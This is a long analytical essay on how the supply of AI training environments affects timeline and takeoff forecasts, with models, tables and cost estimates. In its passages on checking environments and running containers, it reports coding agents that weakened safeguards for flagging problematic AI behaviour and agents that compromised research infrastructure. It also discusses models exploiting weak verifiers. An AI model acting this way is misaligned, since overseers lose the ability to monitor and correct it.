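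Today's models need to see a concept used in many contexts, so adding a paper on a new technique to the next model's training data would not be enough. AI would have to generate examples of the technique in different contexts, which takes time and compute. Companies could also develop training methods that need fewer examples. Forethought expects them to succeed, after which new techniques would no longer require this extra time and compute.

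It gives a further reason for optimism about this phase. AI needs to learn AI research, which AI companies do all day, so they can watch where a model fails, write tests and rubrics for that failure, and build environments to correct it. Human experts can help with this until fairly deep into the explosion. Chan and colleagues similarly distinguish AI research, where an agent can test a change and quickly see the result, from fields such as biology, where feedback is slower, noisier or more expensive.

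Forethought concedes much more about the phase before the explosion, when data bottlenecks "might significantly delay automating AI R&D." There is plenty of data on coding but little that demonstrates research taste, and skills learned in one environment still have limited transfer to others. If that continues, companies may have to record researchers at work or build environments for most parts of the job. Forethought doesn't estimate the length of this delay, but it would be surprised if data problems made the explosion itself take more than twice as long.

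A long delay before AI can do the research would change a timeline model's dates, while the twofold limit applies only to a takeoff model. Forethought's conclusion is about the period after AI can do the research, so it does not show that environments will not hold AI back before then.

Forethought expects that after a software intelligence explosion, AI will learn new jobs from about as little data as people need, because a good learning algorithm can work for a new job even if skills from earlier ones don't carry over. For example, AlphaZero used one algorithm to learn both chess and Go. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their screens and surroundings for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience in each job. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries, AI would learn to automate most work within a year.

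### The case for a longer delay

Critics doubt that the necessary data exists. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI, told Transformer that AI research includes skills with few records, such as coordinating dozens of parallel projects or running computing clusters the size of small cities. He suspects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, collecting the data would take months, the first attempt would fail, and companies would need more time to learn how to use the recordings. These obstacles could lengthen a takeoff by several years.

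Peter McIntyre's company, Trajectory Labs, builds environments for leading AI companies, including some that train models to resist *prompt injection*, hidden instructions that hijack an AI. Writing those tasks takes people who are good at attacking AI systems, and there are few to hire. McIntyre says that builders who try to expand too quickly will "just produce slop," though he allows that this could change. His view calls for some caution because he sells what he describes as scarce, but he also knows what holds up his projects.

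*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) makes a broader argument about what AI can learn inside a data center. For most work, Reed says, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing it. Software is the main exception, because the code is the work itself. A model that learns faster from each example gains nothing where there are no examples. Reed thinks most tasks are where coding would be if the internet had never existed.

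He also doubts that AI could simulate what is missing, because it could not tell whether its simulations were right. Even in software, he notes, maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks. In business or politics, success depends on the reactions of customers, voters and opponents, which do not exist until someone acts. An AI optimizing against its own tests in a datacenter would then appear to approach superintelligence while mainly getting better at the tests.

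Most of this bears on the third of Forethought's phases. Reed grants that AI companies have good data for coding because they are their own customers. He mainly argues that automated AI research would not quickly produce AI that is good at everything else, which is compatible with fast progress at AI research. Reed and Forethought do disagree about whether AI could find a general learning algorithm by practicing on digital tasks. Forethought would develop the algorithm on some digital tasks, such as mathematics and coding, and test it on very different ones, such as accounting software or an online game. Reed does not think AI can judge a learning algorithm without real problems to test it on.

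Forethought's test seems reasonable for AI research, most of which is digital. It is less convincing for managing a company, where practice on software would not reveal what customers want. Davidson replies in Transformer that companies will spend whatever it takes, and that "the market economy will find a way." Money can attract experts into environment building, but it does little to shorten a process that has to happen in real time.

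A different objection, from a reader of Epoch AI's newsletter, is that the easy gains from data will be gone by the time AI automates AI research. Companies will probably have spent tens of billions of dollars by then on environments for every kind of office work, so past progress would overstate what AI labor could add. This is a good reason to expect a lower *r* than history suggests, although new training methods have repeatedly made new kinds of data useful when the old ones stopped yielding gains.

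### If AI could learn on the job

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that the industry of building training environments is hard to reconcile with forecasts of imminent human-level AI. Companies pay suppliers to teach models skills such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel, but people don't rehearse every program they might need before starting a job. He thinks teaching models these skills in advance is pointless if they will soon learn on the job as people do, and that human-level AI is further away than the forecasts say if they won't.

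The usual answer is that environments only need to produce an automated AI researcher, which will then work out how to make AI learn from experience. Patel finds this very implausible, because such a researcher would lack a basic ability that children have. He adds that no one needs to teach a model PowerPoint to automate AI research, so the companies' spending suggests they expect generalization to stay poor. That inference is weak, because companies also sell products to people who use PowerPoint, and Patel accepts that it can be cheaper to teach a common skill once in training than separately for every customer.

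A commenter on the essay proposed a third possibility. A large group of AI agents could notice that it lacked a skill, do the work of thousands of engineers to build training environments for it, and train in them. Each skill might take 1,000 times as much data as a person needs, but with tens of thousands of copies gathering it, the group could learn faster than people do. This would not work for skills that no one can practice many times, such as winning a war.

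How much environment supply matters to a forecast depends on which of these pictures is right. With Patel's fast learner, supply would be almost irrelevant, so a model would lose little by omitting it. In the commenter's version, AI needs an enormous number of environments but builds them itself. Supply limits progress for long only if AI neither learns on the job nor builds its own environments. Patel expects on-the-job learning to arrive gradually, reaching human level in perhaps five to ten years, so demand for environments would also fall gradually.

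### When a handicap stops acceleration

Forethought uses arithmetic to argue that data cannot stop an explosion from accelerating. In its example, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman and one more month to reach superintelligence. If a data problem makes everything take 50% longer, the steps take 6 months and 1.5 months, so the second is still a quarter as long as the first.

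The same holds for a milder acceleration. If the first step takes 4 months and each later one takes *b* = 0.7 times as long as the one before (roughly the value in AI 2027), any number of steps takes at most 4/(1 − 0.7) = 13.3 months. With the AI Futures Model's median *b* of about 1.2, each step would take longer than the last, so there would be no acceleration. The table shows how different data problems change the 13.3-month limit.

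| Data problem | First five steps, in months | Limit on the total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 2.8, 2.0, 1.4, 1.0 | 13.3 months |
| Every step takes 1.5 times as long | 6, 4.2, 2.9, 2.1, 1.4 | 20 months |
| Only the first two steps take 1.5 times as long | 6, 4.2, 2.0, 1.4, 1.0 | 16.7 months |
| Every step after the first takes 1.5 times as long | 4, 4.2, 2.9, 2.1, 1.4 | 18 months |
| Handicap starts at 1 and grows 1.2-fold per step | 4, 3.4, 2.8, 2.4, 2.0 | 25 months |
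| Handicap starts at 1 and grows 1.5-fold per step | 4, 4.2, 4.4, 4.6, 4.9 | none |
| Every step takes one extra month | 5, 3.8, 3.0, 2.4, 2.0 | none |

As Forethought says, a constant handicap leaves the acceleration intact. If companies face the paradigm tax only early on, the delay is even smaller. Passing the human-quality ceiling after the first step can interrupt the acceleration once, so that a 4-month step is followed by one of 4.2 months before the steps shorten again.

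If the handicap instead grows with each step, the time per step is multiplied by *b* times the handicap's growth factor, so acceleration ends if the handicap grows more than 1/*b*-fold, or 1.43-fold, per step. Forethought's guess of at most a doubling allows less growth than that. It corresponds to a total of 26.7 months, or a handicap that grows about 1.21-fold per step. In the research equation, if each step is one doubling of software efficiency, a handicap that grows 1.2-fold per step is equivalent to adding 0.26 to *β*.

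Forethought expects a constant handicap because no step above the ceiling can draw on human data. But the substitute for human data may take more effort at some steps than at others. Better AI needs harder tasks, and if verifiers for those tasks become harder to build faster than AI becomes better at building them, the handicap grows. Nobody has measured this growth. Forethought also describes the opposite case, in which raising data quality has been getting harder as it nears the ceiling but stops getting harder beyond it, so progress accelerates more than past trends would suggest.

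The last row of the table best matches the critics' objection. It assumes that each new generation of AI needs a month of human work that AI cannot shorten, such as recording experts or checking that a verifier rewards the right thing. The month makes the first step 25% longer and the fifth twice as long. The ratio of each step's length to its length without the month keeps growing, by a factor per step that approaches 1/*b*. Steps still get shorter, but never shorter than a month, and ten of them take 23 months instead of 13.

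Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, proves a general version of this limit. He calls the time from one AI system to its improved successor the *generation time*. Infinitely many improvements can fit into a finite period only if the generation time shrinks toward zero fast enough. A fixed minimum generation time makes this impossible, however large each improvement is. Progress can still be faster than exponential, because each generation may bring a bigger gain than the last. A month of human work per generation would therefore not necessarily prevent an explosion.

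Training runs can also impose such a minimum. Chan and colleagues note that they can take three months or more, although companies may be able to improve an existing model repeatedly instead of training a new one. If people can prepare the next environments while the current model trains, the month they spend on this adds nothing to the total time. It adds the most if the new environments have to target weaknesses that appear only once the new model exists, and if people still have to build or check them.

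## How much of environment building AI can already do

If each new generation of AI needs human work on its environments, a forecast depends on how much of that work AI can take over. To include this work, a modeler has to estimate environment building's share of the work behind AI progress and how many times faster the building goes with AI help. No published study appears to measure either number, and the indirect evidence varies widely across parts of the job.

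Builders choose a skill the model lacks, write a task that requires it, code the setting, build the verifier, and check the result for errors and for ways to score without doing the work. If step *i* takes a share *w* of builders' time and AI makes it *u* times as fast, the speed-up for the whole job is

$$U=\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i/u_i}$$

This extends Amdahl's law to steps that AI only partly speeds up. If coding the setting takes 40% of the time and AI makes it instantaneous, the whole job goes only 1.7 times as fast.

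### Software tasks made from existing code

Automation has gone furthest where a working program already exists. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) created tasks by adding bugs to working programs. An AI agent worked out how to install each project and run its tests, and a person checked the installation. Software then introduced the bugs, either by having a language model rewrite functions or by making mechanical edits. About half of the candidate bugs made at least one passing test fail, and these became tasks.

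This produced 50,000 tasks from 128 projects, about 20 times as many as Pan and colleagues had built a few months earlier. Each human check covers a whole project, or about 390 tasks. The team then trained a mid-sized open model on roughly 5,000 successful attempts by a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The trained model solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports that people had screened for quality. That score reflects Claude's skill as well as the quality of the tasks.

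In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) had AI do more of the writing. They started from past changes to open-source code and had a language model write tests for each change, then a matching problem description. This produced more than 8,000 tasks, and a model of the same size trained on them reached 34.4% on the same benchmark. The gap between the two scores is weak evidence about which tasks are better, because the teams also used different training attempts.

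Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) went further in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*. One model inserts bugs into programs and writes tests that define them, and the same model learns to repair such bugs. People supply only the code, installed and ready to run. Training raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. The model also outscored a version trained on human-written problem descriptions and tests throughout training.

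For software repair, AI can write the task, code most of the setting and build a usable verifier, because the program's behavior before the bug provides the correct answer. A builder who wants to teach a model to choose good experiments has no such answer to start from.

Mechanize, an environment company founded by some of GATE's authors, applies the same principle to larger tasks. *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025) describes *replication training*, in which a model receives a detailed specification and has to write a program that behaves exactly like an existing one. The existing program defines correct behavior, even for tasks that would take a person weeks. Mechanize's founders say that writing correct and comprehensive tests still takes substantial engineering effort. The existing program therefore makes a verifier easier to build, but someone still has to decide which behaviors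 to compare and make sure that a partial copy cannot pass.

### Designing tests and judging work

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's recent tests of public models on longer and more open-ended tasks than before. One task was to design new AI evaluations, which is close to the other half of building environments. METR's researchers scored the evaluations, and according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), METR's staff considered none of them useful.

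An evaluation has the same parts as a training environment but must meet a higher standard, because it has to produce information its users want, while an environment only has to help a model learn. A company can also generate thousands of mostly weak environments and keep the few good ones. But this works only if some are good and the company can identify them without much work, and METR's result casts doubt on whether enough would be good.

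In another of METR's tasks, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This task resembles grading with a rubric, as language models do when they serve as graders. Philosophy is an extreme case, and a rubric for a financial report would be easier to apply. Still, a builder who uses AI graders for such work can expect them to miss things that a person would catch.

METR's evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 shows the same division. METR (2026) found the model substantially better than an earlier Anthropic model on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. Epoch AI tested six models on work from its own staff's jobs. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

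AI can also help check an environment. A builder can have a model attempt each task many times and read the high-scoring attempts for signs of cheating. This reveals exploits that current models find, but the next model may find others. Letting agents maintain the checks is also risky. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) mentions an October incident report in which OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards for flagging problematic AI behavior. Agents could weaken a verifier in the same way, although those safeguards were not verifiers, and a model trained against a weakened verifier would learn to exploit it.

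### Success rates at OpenAI

OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), tracks how often the company's agents finish research tasks that staff give them. According to EconoTimes's account of the report, in October agents completed 46% of tasks without human help when the work would take a person an estimated two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise may not be due only to better ability.

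Success also depends on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models, neither of which is environment building. In an earlier report from September, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI sorted its agents' activity using an Epoch AI classification with a "Build" phase for code and datasets. Environment work would mostly belong in that phase, along with every other kind of programming.

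A modeler can use these success rates but has to convert them into speed-ups. Suppose specifying a task and checking the agent's result takes a fraction *c* of the time a person would need to do the task. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, and the person does the whole task after a failure, the expected human time is *c* + (1 − *p*) of that time, and the speed-up is 1 / (*c* + 1 − *p*).

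| Kind of task | Success rate | Speed-up if *c* = 0.1 | Speed-up if *c* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Two to four hours | 46% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Four to eight hours | 35% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Code for running models | 25% | 1.2 | 0.95 |

These figures are probably too low for ordinary coding, because a failed attempt is often partly usable. OpenAI reported in September that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous half year had involved at least one human intervention. A researcher who spends 20 minutes steering an agent to complete a day's work still saves most of the day.

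The figures may be too high for verifiers. A person who checks a set of tests has to think of wrong solutions that the tests would accept, which is most of the work of writing good tests. If checking takes half as long as writing and half of the agent's verifiers are good enough, the speed-up is 1, so AI saves no human time.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives a more direct measurement for a related kind of work. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment compares two models, so the gain over working without AI is presumably larger. But much of environment building has no score as easy to measure as a script's running time.

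### Greenblatt's threshold

In a 2025 Redwood Research essay on reinforcement learning, Ryan Greenblatt roughly estimated that an AI would need a time horizon of at least 24 hours at 80% reliability to build environments mostly without people. He expected AI to reach that level in "maybe like 3 years." He based the estimate on a guess, marked with several question marks, that human engineers need a few days to make a good new class of environments.

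The three years are roughly what an extrapolation gives. In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. From there, 24 hours is 5.8 doublings away. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gives three doubling times, which lead to different dates:

| Period | Doubling time | Years to a 24-hour horizon | Date |
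|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 135 days | 2.2 | Late 2027 |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.0 | Mid-2028 |
| Longer history | 210 days | 3.4 | Late 2028 |

AI seems well ahead of this schedule on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) cites a reconstruction that puts the leading 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on September 1, 2026. The reconstruction converts scores on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks into METR-style horizons rather than measuring them directly.

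Direct measurements of time horizons this long are very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's suite had few tasks that long, and METR had estimated rather than measured the human time for many of them.

Multiplying the horizon by a given factor is also harder at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that between two and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are barely harder for AI. Beyond that range, difficulty rises steadily. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is therefore a much bigger step than going from three minutes to 30. GPT-5's horizon of 25 minutes was near the top of the two-to-30-minute range, so the progress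 since then is more impressive if the reconstruction is right.

Naam himself argues that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do at work. He compares the best model's benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours with 80% horizons based on the success rates of agents inside OpenAI and Google. The benchmark figure is 133 times OpenAI's horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's horizon of about nine minutes. Part of the gap comes from comparing the best model anywhere with the models each company was using. For matching models, Naam puts the ratios at 33 and 41. Tasks at work are also less clearly specified, and some may be impossible.

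AI has probably passed Greenblatt's threshold when measured on benchmarks, but it is far below it when measured on workplace tasks. Environment building includes work of both kinds. Whether a container starts and its tests run is as easy to check as a benchmark result, but deciding whether a task teaches the intended skill takes judgment. METR's models failed to design a useful evaluation when benchmark horizons may already have exceeded a day, which suggests that task length was the wrong thing to extrapolate for work that requires judgment.

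Greenblatt did not expect a sudden change when AI becomes able to build good environments by itself, because before then it can help people build mediocre ones. He already expected some effect from this help, probably a substantial one. A reader asked why it did not play a bigger part in his forecast. Greenblatt had written in the essay that he saw little evidence of such help speeding up progress over the previous year, though he found it hard to tell.

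### Spending and human labor

Greenblatt's essay also has the only published budget for environments that calculates a number of tasks from total spending. He assumed that a leading AI company might spend 5% of its money on environments, and concluded that this "could easily be a billion dollars." By his estimates of 2025 spending, 5% would have been about $1.5 billion at OpenAI but only $300 million at Anthropic. A billion dollars would buy 10 million environments at $100 each, a million at $1,000, or 100,000 at $10,000.

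The total was realistic. A September 2025 TechCrunch article, *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents*, cited a report by The Information that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

Whether a million environments is a lot depends on how long their tasks take. Mechanize's founders estimated that a reinforcement learning run as large as the biggest pretraining runs would need tasks worth about 10,000 years of human work, counting 24 hours a day. That would be about 11 million tasks if each took a person eight hours. At $1,000 each, they would cost $11 billion.

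The cost of a task mostly reflects the wages of the people who make it. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising that rate for attorneys. TechCrunch reported that Mechanize was offering engineers salaries of $500,000 to build environments, or about $250 an hour over a normal working year. At these rates, Barber and Denain's usual price range of $200 to $2,000 per task would buy half an hour to five hours of a lawyer's time, or one to eight hours of an engineer's, before any profit for the supplier. Greenblatt's $100 version assumes an hour of work by a decent software engineer. Because one piece of engineering can produce a batch of similar tasks, the first task in a batch may cost far more than these averages.

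The spending has grown quickly. Mercor, which supplies AI companies with experts to write and grade training tasks, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), an article in Chinese, attributes the figure to a financial document that The Information obtained. About 91% of the revenue came from developers of large models, and Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors.

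At June's pace of $2 billion a year, Mercor's contractors would earn about $1.3 billion. Much of what Mercor's customers buy is grading and demonstrations, not environments. Other totals also combine these categories. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), the six largest Chinese AI companies spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling firms, but the sources give no separate figure for environments.

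Companies and investors are putting money into building environments. In July 2026, Mercor bought the environment builder Deeptune (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). In the same week, Bespoke Labs raised $40 million to build environments, from backers that included people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*).

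Mercor's financial plans suggest that it does not expect AI to do most of this work by 2030. The company expects its gross margin, the part of revenue left after direct costs, to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% in 2030. If contractors remain its main direct cost, their share of revenue would fall from about two thirds to 44%. A company that expected AI to do most of the work would forecast a much steeper fall. But Mercor was raising money on the strength of its network of experts, so its forecast is weak evidence about AI.

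Training also depends on the systems that run the environments. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it shut down the service that runs training containers. OpenAI reports that computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted to the new restrictions, though the drop also reflects a deliberate two-week pause in some training. Securing containers is part of coding the setting, and it will probably take longer as models become more capable.

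### Faster production and better training

Building environments faster produces more of them per hour of human work, but it doesn't necessarily make models learn correspondingly more. Running the tasks also costs money. Greenblatt estimates $10 to $1,000 of computing per hard software task, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each.

If a task costs $1,000 to build and $500 to train on, using AI to cut the building cost to $10 makes building 100 times cheaper but lowers the total only about threefold, from $1,500 to $510. If the AI-built task also teaches half as much, the company has to build and train on two of them to get the same result, and it saves less than a third of the original cost. Greenblatt reasons from this that a company should be willing to spend about as much on building a task as on training with it, at least to within a factor of ten.

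Passing an automatic check also doesn't guarantee that a task will teach anything. About half of the SWE-smith candidates broke a test, as a valid task must. Of the web-search tasks that Chang and colleagues screened, the model solved nearly half either every time or never. If both rates applied to the same set of tasks, only about a quarter of the candidates would be both valid and usefully difficult. Generating more candidates can make up for this at little cost when a program can sort them, but it becomes expensive when an expert has to read each one.

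The self-play experiment by Wei and colleagues is the best evidence that AI-made tasks can be as good as human ones, since the result held throughout training. The experiment covered bug repair, where models already have a lot of human code to learn from. No comparable experiment exists for tasks above the level of the best human work, where builders have nothing to copy.

Learning to build better environments could matter more than building more of them. In Redwood Research's essay, Greenblatt suggests that learning what makes an environment good may drive most of the improvement. Such knowledge makes both the building budget and the training compute more productive. He also expects it to transfer less well than other algorithmic progress to models several years later. If he is right, a modeler who treats every improvement in environments as a permanent gain in software efficiency would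 overestimate how much of the gain lasts.

### The share of progress that comes from environments

Greenblatt wrote the essay mainly to answer people who expected AI progress to jump once companies obtained good environments. He replied that the trend already includes better environments, because he thinks they drove a substantial part of progress in late 2024 and 2025. Even if companies had only recently moved people into environment building, he argued, those people came from other work that was nearly as useful. A trend that has continued for years is the sum of many such shifts, and it would slow down without the next one.

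The two numbers therefore depend on the trend they modify. A forecast that extends a time-horizon trend from 2025 already includes that year's rate of environment building, with any help from AI. Only a further change in that rate should alter the result.

The trend also gives a rough estimate of how much progress came from better environments. Horizons doubled every 135 days in 2025, compared with about every 210 days historically. If better environments caused all of that acceleration and contributed nothing before, they accounted for 36% of progress in 2025. The true share could be smaller, because companies also greatly increased the computing power they used for reinforcement learning, or larger, if environments replaced older sources of progress that were running out.

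Other evidence gives very different shares. Greenblatt's guess about spending implies a share of one twentieth. In the experiments with small models and public text, better data accounted for at least half of software progress, but those experiments did not include environments. One can compare these figures by treating each as the exponent on environments in a Cobb-Douglas formula. This is reasonable for the spending share if companies divide their money well.

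| Basis for the estimate | Share | Effect on progress of ten times as many environments |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's guess about spending | 5% | 1.1 times as fast |
| All of the 2025 acceleration | 36% | 2.3 times as fast |
| Half of software progress, as for text | 50% | 3.2 times as fast |

The spending figure is probably too low for this purpose because it is a share of everything a company spends, including the cost of serving customers. Environments would be a larger share of the research budget alone. All three figures also depend on the assumption that other inputs can substitute fairly well for environments. If they cannot, a shortage of environments could hold back everything else, even though environments are a small share of today's spending.

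### A speed-up for the whole job

The speed-up formula requires the share of builders' time spent on each step, which no company has published. The table below therefore uses assumed shares, and speed-ups chosen to fit the evidence on each step. One column covers software tasks made from existing code, and the other covers tasks that teach research judgment.

| Step | Assumed share of time | Speed-up for software tasks | Speed-up for research judgment |
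|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a skill | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Writing the task | 15% | 10 | 2 |
| Coding the setting | 35% | 10 | 5 |
| Building the verifier | 20% | 10 | 1 |
| Checking for errors and exploits | 20% | 2 | 1 |
| Whole job | 100% | 3.7 | 1.6 |

Even if AI coded the setting instantly, the speed-up for research judgment would rise only from 1.6 to 1.7. If AI instead made building and checking verifiers three times as fast, the speed-up would rise to 2.6. For the software tasks, choosing skills and checking would take up about three quarters of the remaining time, so progress in those steps matters most there as well.

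A company can raise its average speed-up by building more of the environments that AI is good at building. OpenAI, for example, could have many bug-repair tasks and still be waiting for a few hundred good tasks in research judgment. A modeler who uses one speed-up for all environments should therefore base it on the skills that the next milestone requires. That speed-up is closer to the software column for an Automated Coder and closer to the other column for an AI that replaces researchers.

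## Calculating how far the choice moves a forecast date

No published forecast appears to include a run that varies only the supply of training environments, or only how much AI speeds up building them. The closest thing to an estimate is Forethought's guess, made without running a model, that data problems would at most double the length of a software intelligence explosion. The calculation below is therefore an original illustration with assumed inputs, and its results do not come from any of the forecasting models.

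### Two kinds of work

The method has the same two steps that *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* describes in AI 2027's forecasts: an estimate of the time needed without AI's help, then a speed-up to divide it by. Suppose a milestone is four years away at today's pace, and divide the work into environment building and everything else. The CES formula combines the two:

$$\text{speed}=\left[(1-s)\,R^{\rho}+s\,E^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

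Here *s* is the weight of environment building, *E* is how many times faster than today environments are built, and *R* is how many times faster than today all other work is done. The wait is four years divided by the overall speed. If *E* equals *R*, the overall speed is also *R*, whatever the values of *s* and *ρ*.

The main case uses an *s* of 0.2. The alternatives of 0.05 and 0.5 roughly match the lowest and highest shares that the indirect evidence suggests. Transformer reports guesses that AI companies use around 20% of their computing power to generate data, which loosely supports the main case. However, those guesses cover every kind of data and measure a share of compute rather than a share of progress.

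For *R*, a value of 3 represents AI that helps a great deal but still works alongside people. This is further off than it sounds, because Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that even doubling overall progress would require staff to work about five times as fast, or about eight times as fast under the AI Futures Model. A value of 10 represents the start of a takeoff. Forethought guesses that when AI alone can do as much research as people alone, the two together might contribute ten times as much as people do.

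The table gives the wait in years. In the first row, AI speeds up environment building as much as everything else. In the other rows, building continues at today's pace (*E* = 1).

| Environment building | *ρ* | *R* = 3 | *R* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps up with other work | any | 1.33 | 0.40 |
| Today's pace, *s* = 0.05 | −0.155 | 1.42 | 0.46 |
| Today's pace, *s* = 0.05 | −1 | 1.47 | 0.58 |
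| Today's pace, *s* = 0.2 | −0.155 | 1.69 | 0.68 |
| Today's pace, *s* = 0.2 | −1 | 1.87 | 1.12 |
| Today's pace, *s* = 0.5 | −0.155 | 2.36 | 1.40 |
| Today's pace, *s* = 0.5 | −1 | 2.67 | 2.20 |

With *s* at 0.2, *ρ* at −1 and the four years starting in January 2027, an *R* of 3 gives a date of May 2028 if AI also speeds up building and November 2028 if it does not. An *R* of 10 gives May 2027 and February 2028, respectively.

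The results for a *ρ* of −1 are easy to check by hand, because the formula then works as if the two kinds of work came one after the other. Of the four years, 3.2 are other work and 0.8 are environment building. Tripling the speed of the other work cuts its duration to 1.07 years, and adding the unchanged 0.8 gives 1.87 years.

AI will probably speed up building to some extent, so the real answer should lie between the extremes. The rough speed-ups worked out earlier were 1.6 for environments that teach research judgment and 3.7 for software tasks. With *s* at 0.2 and *ρ* at −1, they give the following waits in years:

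| Speed-up of environment building, *E* | *R* = 3 | *R* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.87 | 1.12 |
| 1.6 | 1.57 | 0.82 |
| 3.7 | 1.28 | 0.54 |
| Same as *R* | 1.33 | 0.40 |

A modest speed-up, raising *E* from 1 to 1.6, saves 0.3 years in both columns, which is more than half of what full parity would save when *R* is 3. Raising *E* further to 3.7 saves almost another 0.3 years. A forecaster can therefore largely settle on a date without deciding whether AI will "automate" environment building. It is more useful to find out whether builders are getting 1.6 times or 3.7 times as much done.

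### Why the effect is larger in a takeoff

With *s* at 0.2 and *ρ* at −1, leaving building at today's pace makes the wait 1.4 times as long when *R* is 3, and 2.8 times as long when *R* is 10. The general expression for this ratio is

$$\frac{\text{wait}}{\text{wait if }E=R}=\left[(1-s)+s\left(\frac{R}{E}\right)^{-\rho}\right]^{-1/\rho}$$

The ratio depends on *R* and *E* only through *R*/*E*, which measures how far environment building lags behind other work. Early on, the lag cannot be large because AI has not sped up any work much. If AI has tripled the speed of all other work, environment building with no speedup lags by only a factor of three.

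In an actual forecast, *R* rises as AI improves. Suppose it rises exponentially from 1 to 10 over the four years' worth of progress, again with *s* at 0.2 and *ρ* at −1:

| Part of the progress | Building keeps up | Building stays at today's pace | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 1.19 years | 1.35 years | 14% |
| Second half | 0.38 years | 0.70 years | 86% |

A milestone at the halfway point, such as an Automated Coder, would arrive two months later. The second half, which would otherwise last less than five months, would take four months longer. An assumption that barely affects a timeline model can therefore nearly double the length of a takeoff.

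The calendar delay has a limit, however. With *ρ* at −1, it can never exceed the 0.8 years that the building takes at today's pace. With *ρ* at −0.155, the delay is shorter at high speed, falling from 4.2 months when *R* is 3 to 3.4 months when *R* is 10. The delay matters more in a takeoff because the takeoff is so short.

Forethought guesses that the wait would at most double. In the expression above, with *s* at 0.2 and *ρ* at −1, the wait doubles when building environments falls behind other work by a factor of six. With *ρ* at −0.155, it doubles at a factor of 18. Forethought expects AI to design environments itself, so its view can reasonably be read as implying a lag of less than a factor of six. The lag would be larger if people still wrote most verifiers during an intelligence explosion.

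### How well other work can substitute for environments

The choice of *ρ* makes a large difference, and nobody has estimated it for training environments. The value of −0.155 is the AI Futures Model's estimate for coding labor and experiment compute. According to Forethought, economists' estimates for labor and capital elsewhere in the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15.

If *s* is 0.2 and environment building stays at today's pace while other work becomes infinitely fast, the maximum speed of progress depends on *ρ*. With *ρ* at −1, the maximum is 5 times today's speed. With *ρ* at −0.4, an estimate for American manufacturing, it is 56 times. With *ρ* at −0.155, it is about 32,000 times, so in practice there is no ceiling.

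Forethought argues for values close to zero for labor and compute in AI research. Most economic estimates come from the short run, when companies have to use new workers with their existing equipment and procedures. Over longer periods, companies reorganize around whatever is plentiful, and the estimates rise toward zero. AI systems doing research might think fast enough to reorganize in days or weeks. For environments, reorganizing could mean developing training methods that need fewer tasks. Forethought also notes that the estimates come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied by about a factor of two, so they are not a reliable guide far beyond that range. The same caution applies to the −0.155 in the table.

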